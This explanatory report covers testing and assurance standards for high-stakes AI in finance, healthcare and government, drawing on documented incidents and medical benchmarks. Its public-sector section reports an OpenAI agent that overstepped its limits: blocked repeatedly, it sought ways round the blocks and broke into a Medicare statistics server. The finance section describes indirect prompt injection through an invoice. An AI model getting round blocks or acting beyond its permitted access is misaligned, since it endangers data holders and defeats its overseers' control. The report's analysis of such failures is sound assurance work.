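# Testing and assurance standards for high-stakes AI in finance, healthcare and government

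## What testing, assurance and certification mean for AI

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether people can trust an AI system for a given use, and communicating the evidence to those who rely on it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and includes activities ranging from risk assessments and bias audits to mathematical proofs that a system meets a requirement. Testing supplies much of the evidence. Certification comes late in the process, when an independent body confirms in writing that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. Assurance matters most in high-stakes uses, where an error can seriously harm a person's health, finances, liberty or legal entitlements, or a wider system.

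### One model, three products

Suppose a bank, a hospital and a benefits agency all license the same language model. The bank uses it to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The hospital uses it to draft discharge notes, which tell the patient and the family doctor what happened on the ward and what treatment should follow. The agency uses it to explain to claimants who qualifies for a payment. A general-purpose model that many different products run on is called a foundation model. The supplier has probably tested this one at length, but that testing does not prove that any of the three products works.

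In the *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), 17 organisations with language-model applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the pilot. Standard Chartered brought a tool that drafts emails for its wealth managers to send to clients, and worried that the emails might breach rules on investment advice. Changi General Hospital brought a tool that summarises medical reports, and worried that it might get facts and follow-up recommendations wrong for individual patients. Fourtitude, which offers a customer-service chatbot to public-sector bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried that the chatbot might produce content that offends religious, cultural or racial sensitivities.

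Each of those worries is the start of a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what route and to whom, and how people would notice the harm and undo it. The three imaginary products need very different threat models. At the bank, a fraudster might get the chatbot to reveal account details, but the customer would see money missing and the bank could refund it. At the hospital, harm can happen without an attacker. If the draft omits a changed dose and a tired doctor signs it, the mistake surfaces when the patient is readmitted, if it surfaces at all. At the agency, a wrong explanation may persuade someone who qualifies not to apply, and because that person never files a claim, the agency has no record of the error.

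Testers therefore need to examine the deployed configuration, meaning the whole product as users encounter it: model version, instructions, data sources, tools, filters and human checks. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a product into three layers. An outer shell of ordinary code connects it to other systems. A middle layer assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives, from the user's question, standing instructions and outside documents. The model is the core layer. Many faults arise in the interaction between layers. For example, a formatting error in the shell can produce a wrong prompt, and so a wrong answer, even when the model is working properly.

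In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) measured how much one added component can change a model's safety. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first directly and then with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and gives the model the best matches to answer from. In this study, the models received the five best matches from English Wikipedia. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The rate was still 7.9% when the retrieved passages were harmless, so bad documents explain little of the rise. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse questions asked without sources, but does not carry over to summarising sources.

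The models in that experiment are now old, and another model did the scoring, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current systems. Not every model got much worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also started at 0.3% and rose only to 0.7% with harmless documents. The safety ranking of the eleven models stayed mostly the same, so a buyer does learn something from tests of the bare model. But two models with identical scores on their own differed by a factor of ten inside the same product, which nobody could have predicted from the original scores. Results also failed to transfer for attack prompts, which had broken the bare models but stopped working once retrieval was on.

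Validation checks that a system does what its intended use requires, while verification checks only that it matches its written specification. Suppose a hospital's specification calls for a note listing every medicine in the electronic record. A product could pass verification but fail validation, because changes the pharmacist made that morning don't reach the record until evening. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that validation requires knowledge of the use and its setting, while verification does not. A buyer who sees "validated" in a sales document therefore needs to know which use the product was validated for. The terms are still unsettled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announced a draft evaluation framework, asked for comments on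 the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

### Why language models strain ordinary software testing

A conventional test fixes an input, states the expected output and compares it with the actual output. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) says such tests assume that the same input will always yield the same predictable output. Much of an AI product still fits that assumption, and Ma and colleagues would keep the ordinary tests of functions, interfaces and load for the software around the model. The assumption fails for the model itself and the prompts that feed it.

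Claimants can type anything into the agency's chatbot, including misspelt questions, messages in two languages and sudden changes of subject late in a conversation. No list of test questions can include every possible input, which is why there is interest in test coverage, the share of relevant situations, users and failure types that a set of tests exercises. For ordinary code, programmers measure coverage as the percentage of lines or branches that the tests run. That percentage means little for a model, because its behaviour depends on learned parameters and hardly at all on branches that someone wrote. Ma and colleagues suggest converting prompts into points in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together, then looking for regions without tests. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard for how much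 testing is enough for systems that act through software tools, and teams use their own judgement on each project. A buyer can't interpret a supplier's claim of "95% coverage" without knowing what the percentage measures.

A language model's outputs also vary. The model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to them, so identical prompts can get different replies. Even with the randomness turned off, hardware and implementation details can alter the output, according to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). Small changes in wording and configuration add to the variation, a point central to *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025). As Huo and colleagues describe, a test may pass once and fail the next time though nobody has changed the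 product. If a fault appears in one reply out of twenty, a single run of the test will miss it 95% of the time.

Testers also need a way to decide whether an answer is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. Comparing the wording with an approved answer is unreliable, because two good discharge notes may share hardly a sentence, while a dangerous note may differ from an approved one only by a missing "not". The two most popular solutions in the Singapore pilot were human review, which does not scale, and model judges, which are language models that score another system's answers and that humans must calibrate. Metamorphic testing does not require a known correct answer. For example, a tester rewords a claimant's question without changing the facts and checks that the entitlement in the reply stays the same. This catches inconsistent answers, but not a chatbot that gives everyone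 the same wrong rule.

A bank that rents access to a model over the internet may not control when the supplier replaces or retunes it. Ma and colleagues list model version, along with prompt and context, among the factors that determine an output, and give it as one reason the same input can produce different results at different times. Changes to the model, the data or the users can all cause drift, which is a change in a system's performance after release. In its 2025 outline, NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound for similar reasons. A test report applies only to the configuration tested and the date of the test, so it ought to state both.

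These difficulties grow when the model acts as well as writes. Huo and colleagues give the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent, a program in which a model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. A misreading in the first step can spread through dozens of later ones without any error message. A tester who checks only the final yes or no will miss much of this, so Huo and colleagues want testers to examine the recorded steps as well.

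### From claim to evidence to decision

In industries such as rail and nuclear power, operators write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The simplest version goes from a claim to evidence to a decision. For the hospital, the claim might be that on two medical wards, with a doctor checking every draft, no more than one signed note in a thousand will omit a change of medicine. The evidence might combine a comparison of drafts with the full records of past patients and an experiment on how often doctors catch omissions that researchers planted. Somebody with authority then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, whether one in a thousand is tolerable, and whether to release the tool, restrict it or send it back.

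*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) describes much the same sequence for all kinds of goods and services. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. An assessor examines the object and produces a test, inspection or audit report. Somebody then uses the report to decide whether the object meets the requirements, and a written statement, called the attestation, follows. Later surveillance checks whether the statement still holds. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, places a review between the evidence and the decision to check whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient. It also cautions that a statement of conformity does not by itself amount to a legal guarantee.

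The chain can break at any link. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot assure buyers that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. The hospital's claim about medicines has the same gap if the real danger is missed follow-up appointments. Other problems are more typical of AI. Testers may have used last spring's model, or the supplier's demonstration version with no patient records attached. The results will often be probabilities, and NIST warns that the people who receive them need to understand this. Test results cannot settle how many errors are too many. That is a judgement about patients and the alternatives to the tool, and a named person should answer for it.

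### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's relationship to the product. A first-party check is done by the organisation that makes or provides the product. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator acting to protect the public. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who works under the maker's control is still doing a first-party check. The Singapore pilot required testers to come from a different organisation than the builder or deployer. Whether their work was third-party in the ISO/IEC sense would depend on who controlled it.

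The buyer of an AI product can also be partly its maker. A hospital that tests a model it bought is a second party. But if it also wrote the model's instructions, connected the patient records and set the rules for human review, it is arguably the provider of the system as deployed, which would make its tests of that system first-party tests.

Independent testers also tend to know less about the system they are testing. NIST describes a supply chain in which a model's developer has deep insight into the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. An outside tester may start with neither kind of knowledge. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms name lack of access to information as a barrier to their work. Their clients hold material back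 for commercial reasons or because they are unsure what is safe to share. Independence makes a favourable result more believable only if the tester had enough information to find problems.

Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation have different meanings. Testing determines one or more characteristics by a set procedure, without judging whether the result is acceptable. For example, a test might show that a bank's chatbot gave a wrong interest rate in 7 of 500 conversations. An auditor gathers information and judges how far the object of the audit meets requirements fixed beforehand, for instance whether the bank investigated those seven errors as its own policy demands. Certification is a third party's statement that the object meets the requirements; when the maker issues the statement, it is called a declaration. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier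 or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent, so strictly speaking a chatbot cannot be accredited. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, some certificates cover a product and others cover how an organisation manages its work, so the scope is the first thing to look for.

### Kinds of evidence

The pilot's testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, except to test content safety. Questions about a hospital's own reports or a bank's own policies need test cases built from those materials. Even good test cases leave out the people around the system, and NIST cautions that a system which works well in one evaluation may do worse when people and organisations interact with it differently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, describes consistent practices for AI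 evaluation as only beginning to emerge. The case for a high-stakes deployment will need several kinds of evidence, because each kind leaves some questions unanswered.

| Evidence | What people can learn from it | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | Which harms have already happened, and by what route | How common they are, since many go unreported |
| Benchmarks and scripted tests | How often the system gives acceptable answers to known tasks | Whether real users bring such tasks |
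| Red-teaming: people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave | Whether a determined opponent can find a failure | How often ordinary users would meet it |
| Experiments with users | Whether staff or customers decide better with the system, and catch its errors | Whether they behave the same way outside the study |
| Shadow deployment: the system runs on real cases, but its output stays out of the decisions | How it copes with the real mix of cases | How people would react to its output |
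| Pilots and live trials | What happens when people act on the output | Rare harms, and results at other sites |
| Live monitoring | Whether performance drifts after release | Harms that leave no trace in the logs, such as a claim that nobody filed |

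## What incidents show about the threats in each sector

The threat models above for the bank, the hospital and the benefits agency were informed guesses. Documented incidents can correct those guesses because they record what went wrong, who suffered and who noticed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. The accidents matter at least as much as the attacks, since eight of the ten main cases below involved no attacker.

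Four of the ten incidents (Knight Capital's trading loss, Earnest's lending decisions, and the Australian and Dutch benefits scandals) did not involve generative AI, which is software that produces new text, sound or images. They are still useful, partly because official investigators examined them in detail, and partly because most of the faults were in the rules, data and procedures around the software, and a language model would need those too.

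### Finance

A bank's threat model starts with people trying to steal its money. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but on a video call soon afterwards the chief financial officer and several colleagues looked and sounded right. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million). Fraudsters had used AI to fake everyone else on the call. Hong Kong police said the fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office.

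The weak point at Arup was a payment procedure that let staff accept a familiar face as proof of identity. No AI system at the company failed, so testing a model's answers would not have helped. A drill would have exposed the weakness. Testers impersonate an executive, ask for an urgent transfer, and record whether anyone rings the executive back on a number already on file. Banks that identify customers by voice need the same drill with cloned voices.

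Thieves may soon have less need to fool a person. If a bank lets an AI agent pay invoices, a thief can hide an instruction in an invoice, and the agent may follow it. Natanzi and Tang call this indirect prompt injection and point out that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

Lenders can also harm applicants when no thief is involved. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a US student-loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleged that one of Earnest's models used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults at a given college. Applicants were therefore assessed partly on whether other people from their college had defaulted. The office alleged that the model was more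 likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, in approvals and in loan terms, and that a separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

Refused applicants would have had difficulty noticing any of this. A student can't see who else got a loan, and the office alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were also inaccurate. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, which is a worse outcome for one group under a rule that never mentions the group. The basic test divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7. The lender should then find out which variable produces the gap and how much accuracy the model loses without it.

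ABA Banking Journal (2025) dates Earnest's AI-based lending models to 2014, well before lenders had language models. The same problem applies to language models too, and one popular test of them would miss it. Testers often change the name on a loan file and check that the recommendation stays the same. Earnest's model would probably have passed this test, because the alleged penalty came through the applicant's college. Testers also need to compare outcomes across real groups of applicants. With a language model, details such as college or neighbourhood are also harder to remove, because they may appear anywhere in an applicant's letter rather than in one spreadsheet column.

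Mistakes in installing and testing its own software quickly led to heavy losses at Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it. Before trading on 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent out its orders, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused an old switch, which on the missed server still turned on a function that Knight had abandoned in 2003. That function kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete, because Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the rest. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

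The loss fell mainly on Knight's shareholders, and outside investors had to rescue the firm within days. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven correct servers. Knight needed to compare what was running on all eight servers, because a test of the new code alone would have found nothing wrong. It also needed to check that the router stopped once an order was complete, and to have a loss limit that would halt trading whatever the cause. Firms that let AI agents place orders need all three safeguards, since an agent can repeat a mistake as fast as Knight's router did.

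The fault at Knight stayed mostly within one firm. If many banks rent the same model, one supplier's fault could affect them all at once, but there is much less evidence for this threat. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes about four hours in which users of two OpenAI products had trouble uploading files, and mentions no harm beyond inconvenience. A bank can rehearse such an outage by switching the model off for an afternoon and seeing whether staff can still serve customers, but this would not show what would happen if all its competitors turned to the same substitute.

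Wrong advice is another threat that the main finance cases don't document, although Standard Chartered worried about it in the Singapore pilot. In the nearest well-known example, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The passenger discovered the error when the airline refused the refund, but someone who gets bad advice about a pension may not find out for decades.

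### Healthcare

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The man spent about three weeks in hospital and recovered.

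The doctors worked out the cause from abnormal blood results and from what the man told them once he was well enough. They never saw his conversation with the chatbot, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can be a sensible answer in other settings, such as cleaning, so a test with a scripted question and one approved answer could have passed the chatbot. The test needed a follow-up in which a grader checks whether the chatbot finds out that the user intends to eat the substance.

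That model is long out of date, and a newer one may well handle the question better. The case is still relevant to the threat model because the man had no doctor to check the answer and lacked the knowledge to recognise it as dangerous. No hospital had bought or configured the chatbot, so no hospital's tests would have covered it.

Software that writes medical records can introduce a different kind of error by inventing speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent story. Inventions were somewhat more frequent for speakers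 with aphasia (1.7% against 1.2%), who are also among the people least able to object to them. Long pauses also seemed to make inventions more likely.

The recordings were interviews from a research archive, not medical consultations, and the researchers tested a 2023 version of Whisper. They found invented text by transcribing each recording twice and reading the transcripts that differed. This method would miss any invention that appeared identically both times, so 1% is probably an underestimate. A hospital could run the same test on its own recordings if it has kept them. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose medical note-taking tool used Whisper, erased the original audio for data safety reasons, so a doctor who later doubts a sentence in a note cannot check it against the recording.

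The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system, gives clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information. Nobody knows whether the tools have harmed anyone. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General warned in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. Staff could copy the tools' output into patients' records, where inaccuracies or omissions could affect diagnosis and treatment.

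The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the final report from June, explains how the gap arose. US federal agencies must identify "high-impact" uses of AI and take precautions with them, including testing before release. The VA did this for Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts notes, but not for the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines. The inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and found that 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. Staff were therefore using the chat tools for much the same job as Ambient AI Scribe, but without the special safeguards. The inspectors rejected the comparison with search engines because a chat tool composes new text, whereas a search engine finds links.

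Inspectors went looking for problems and found the fault. The VA could have arranged a test fairly easily by running the shared prompts on past consultations and asking clinicians to compare each draft with the full record. To show what such a test might find, the inspectors cite Asgari and colleagues (2025), who measured errors in clinical notes written by a language model. Invented content made up 1.5% of the notes, and 44% of it was serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. That is roughly seven serious inventions and six serious omissions per thousand sentences.

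These two errors are about equally common in that study, but a missing allergy is much harder for a doctor to catch than an invented symptom. The doctor who saw the patient may notice the invented symptom, but a note that omits an allergy still reads perfectly well, so the doctor has to remember the allergy or go back to the source. The VA's leaders stressed each user's responsibility for checking, which relies heavily on a tired clinician's attention. None of the three healthcare cases shows how often clinicians trust a bad draft, which can only be measured by experiments that plant errors on purpose.

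The health service accepted two of the inspectors' recommendations outright and one in principle, with a target date of April 2027. Its plans include performance checks before deployment, continuing monitoring, and an AI category in the system staff use to report safety problems.

### The public sector

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme for recovering benefit overpayments. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match, the program often spread the annual figure evenly across the year. It used no machine learning. Suppose someone earns A$13,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. The program divides the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and counts A$500 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, although the person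 truthfully reported earning nothing in those months.

The government then asked people to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, it used the averaged figure to calculate a debt. This moved the burden of proof from the agency to people who were often poor, ill or hard to reach, and who could not switch to another benefits agency. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after debt demands.

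Checking the averaged income against real payslips in a few hundred closed cases would have exposed the error within weeks. But ignorance was probably not the main problem. The royal commission's 2023 report describes legal advice from 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging had no proper basis in law. In 2017 tribunal members overturned individual debts for the same reason, but the agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It stopped averaging only in late 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. A test is of little use if managers can ignore the result, and this applies equally to tests of language models. Putting the burden of proof on the recipient would also remain a problem, because a chatbot that confidently explains a false debt may make people even less likely to contest it.

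In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a program trained on past cases to score applications for risk from 2013, and officials examined the highest scorers. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a foreign nationality raised the score and that officials did not learn why the program had selected an application. A parent who had made a small error in the paperwork might then have to repay the whole year's benefit. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families. Many fell deep into debt, and authorities took more than a thousand of the affected children into care. The program was only part of the cause, since a special fraud team also pursued families without using it.

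Parents complained for years. A lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament gradually established that the complaints formed a pattern, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. To test the scoring program, the authority could have investigated a random sample of applications without looking at their scores. The results would have shown whether high scorers made more errors, and whether the program flagged honest foreigners more often than honest Dutch citizens. Past fraud cases alone can't answer these questions, because they reflect whom officials chose to investigate. An agency that uses a language model to rank claims for checking should run the same test.

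New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which used a language model, in October 2023 to help business owners. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found it telling employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. When ten of The Markup's staff separately asked the voucher question, all ten got the same wrong answer, so a consistency test would not have caught the error. City lawyers could have caught it before launch by testing the chatbot on a list of settled legal questions with known answers.

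No one has identified a tenant or worker harmed by the chatbot's advice, which is unsurprising because the people at risk never used it. A tenant turned away by a landlord has no reason to suspect that the landlord had asked a city website for advice. Because the advice is official, a landlord may also reasonably think it needs no checking.

In the last case, unlike the others, the public agency wasn't using the AI. In June 2026 OpenAI staff asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, looked for ways around the blocks and gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, adds that the agent lacked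 the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution. At the Medicare site it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the prime minister knew of no individual affected by the breach. The larger worry is the other data held by Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. According to the national audit office (ANAO), the agency holds data on about 27.5 million people. The government found no sign that the intrusion had spread to the agency's wider network.

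The breach took a long time to discover. Information Age reports that it happened on 19 June, Australian time, and that OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff read the email nearly 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

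The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, because agencies' well-tested procedures for malicious attacks did not fit an intrusion with no malicious person behind it.

Two tests might have prevented the breach. Services Australia could have hired people to attack the website, and they might have found that it accepted commands from strangers. OpenAI could have given the agent the same task in a sealed copy of the internet, blocked the obvious sources, and watched what it did. The finished summary of medical spending might have looked fine, so a grader would have needed to check the recorded steps, as with the loan-approving agent described earlier. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service,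 drew the same lesson from an intrusion by another OpenAI agent in 2026.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. By November the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

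A benefits agency therefore needs a threat model that covers two separate threats, the agency itself and outsiders who want its data. In these incidents, the agency did more damage, by applying a wrong rule or a biased score to everyone and leaving each person to prove the mistake. The outsiders now include AI agents that break in without being told to.

### What incident records leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the number of failures and the number of uses are usually both unknown. The bromide report describes one patient out of an unknown number who have asked a chatbot about their diet. The VA inspectors found no means of measuring how widely staff use the chat tools for clinical work. Counting entries in an incident database does not help much either, because the count depends on what journalists choose to write about. For example, the OECD's monitor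 has an entry for a four-hour upload fault that harmed no one, and it labels the entry's text as AI-generated from a news article.

Most near misses go unreported. A doctor who deletes an AI-invented sentence before signing a note has caught an error the hospital would want to know about, but has little reason to report it. The VA's reporting system accepts close calls and receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence of safety, because the form had no category for AI and the VA couldn't tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. If 50 reports did involve a chat tool and each had a 1% chance of mentioning it, the search would still find nothing about 60% of the time.

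The known cases are also unrepresentative. Each surfaced because someone with time, skill or legal power looked into it, such as a state attorney general, a newsroom, a team of doctors or a company searching its own logs. Such investigators are least likely to look into small harms to isolated people that have no obvious link to software. Unfair refusals and unclaimed benefits fit that description well, so they are probably more common than recorded, though nobody can say by how much.

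Hindsight also makes testing look more effective than it would have been. It is easy to name a test that would have caught a known failure, but before launch, Knight's engineers or the city's lawyers would have had to pick that test out of hundreds of plausible ones.

### The sectors compared

The differences between the sectors are less clear-cut than their reputations suggest. Finance had the fastest loss among these incidents, but unfair lending can go on for years. Money is easier to return than health, but the Dutch families' experience shows that a wrongful debt can do damage that a refund can't repair. The clearest difference is in who can notice the harm. A firm usually finds out when it loses its own money, while a patient or claimant may never learn of an error, or may know about it and be unable to get anyone to listen. Whether these differences justify separate standards also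 depends on how much of the testing the sectors could share, which is discussed in the chapter on minimum tests.

| | Finance | Healthcare | Public sector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of harm | Thieves, biased lending models, faulty software releases | Honest errors: invented text, omissions, advice without a warning | The agency's own rules and scores, wrong official advice, intruding agents |
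| Victim | Customers, refused applicants, the firm and its owners | Patients, usually one at a time | Claimants who cannot go elsewhere; tenants and workers who never used the system |
| Speed | 45 minutes at Knight; possibly years for unfair lending | Three months in the bromide case; a wrong note can matter the same day | Years for Robodebt and the Dutch affair; hours for the Medicare portal |
| Visibility | High when money goes missing, low when a lender refuses someone unfairly | Low, especially for omissions and where no recording survives | People see their own debt at once, but the pattern can stay hidden for years |
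| Reversibility | Firms can often repay money, but not a lost chance to study | Sometimes full recovery, sometimes none | Agencies can refund debts, but not lost years, broken families or deaths |
| Remedy | Refunds, settlements, and limits that halt trading | Treatment, a corrected record, a warning to other clinicians | Appeals, court rulings, public inquiries, compensation |

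## Scripted tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks

A list of legal questions with settled answers could have caught the MyCity chatbot's errors. Such a list becomes a scripted test once the testers set a limit on how many wrong answers they will accept. It becomes a benchmark if its makers publish it so that people can compare systems.

### How testers build a test set

Testers of the hospital's discharge-note tool start from its intended use and threat model. They might draw 300 past admissions at random and add 100 difficult ones, such as those of patients whose dose changed on the day they went home. They use the random cases to estimate how the tool performs in ordinary work, and the difficult ones to see how it handles known dangers. They should score the two groups separately, because a combined score would not show how the tool performed on either.

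Experts then write scoring criteria for each case. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has sensible rules for this, although they are instructions for a language model that drafts the criteria. Each criterion describes an outcome, uses the patient's actual values and has a yes-or-no answer. "Mentions the creatinine result" (creatinine is a measure of kidney function) is too loose, because a note with the wrong result would pass. "Gives creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is better. Where a decision could endanger the patient, one criterion is the absence of a dangerous recommendation. For discharge notes, the hospital also needs criteria for what must be present, because omissions are hard for a doctor to spot.

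Testers run each case several times because the tool's replies vary. If the tool omits a changed dose in one run out of five, its average score may still look fine, so testers should report the worst run as well as the average.

Marking takes the most time. Five runs of 400 cases produce 2,000 notes, and a doctor spending ten minutes on each would need about 330 hours to mark them. Testers therefore tend to give most of the marking to a model judge and have people check a sample.

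The hospital should write down its pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it will be strongly tempted to decide afterwards that 91% was good enough. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a reply that scores below a threshold calibrated with physicians. This is stricter than a plain average, but it still counts criteria regardless of which ones the reply missed. The hospital could add a short list of must-pass items, so that a note fails, whatever its total score, if it doesn't mention that a blood thinner was stopped.

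### Benchmarks in medicine and finance

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the best-known medical benchmark of this kind. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for its conversations, in which the user is either a member of the public or a health professional. Each criterion carries points, and harmful statements lose points. Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. A reply might earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 5 for plain language. A reply that meets the other two criteria but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance scores 50%, although the user may die.

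The benchmark does cover some of the dangers in the previous chapter. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes seven themes, including context-seeking, which tests whether a model asks for important details that are missing. ChatGPT didn't do this when the doctors in the bromide case asked it what could replace chloride. Another theme, emergency referrals, penalises needless alarm as well as missed emergencies.

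OpenAI's o3 led at HealthBench's launch with 60%. In February 2026, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Baichuan, reported 65.1% for the company's own model and 63.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the same two models scored 44.4% and 42.0%, up from a top score of about 32% at the launch. Developers have since released several stronger models, so these scores are slightly out of date. A score of 65% means that the replies earned 65% of the available points on average, not that 65% of the replies were safe.

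*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, points out that average scores hide weak worst-case performance. Scores for 2025 models fell by about a third when graders looked at the worst replies. A patient gets one reply, so a hospital should want to know the worst-case score of any current model it plans to use.

*InclusionMed* (2026) describes two newer benchmarks that are closer to what clinicians do at work. HealthBench Professional uses clinicians' own queries. PhysicianBench puts the model in an isolated medical-record system, where it has to find a patient's data, carry out instructions and document what it did. The model succeeds on a case only if it passes every checkpoint, and cases average nearly seven checkpoints. A model that passes 95% of checkpoints would complete only about 71% of cases if its errors fell at random. The 71% figure is more informative for a hospital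 that lets software write to real records.

NOHARM, which a US research group published in late 2025, measures how much harm a model's recommendation could do. It uses real cases in which a primary-care doctor had consulted a specialist, and experts rated the harm of each possible action. The worst of the 31 models tested made severely harmful errors in about 22% of cases, and roughly three quarters of all errors were omissions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the share of omissions supports the worry about discharge notes that leave things out.

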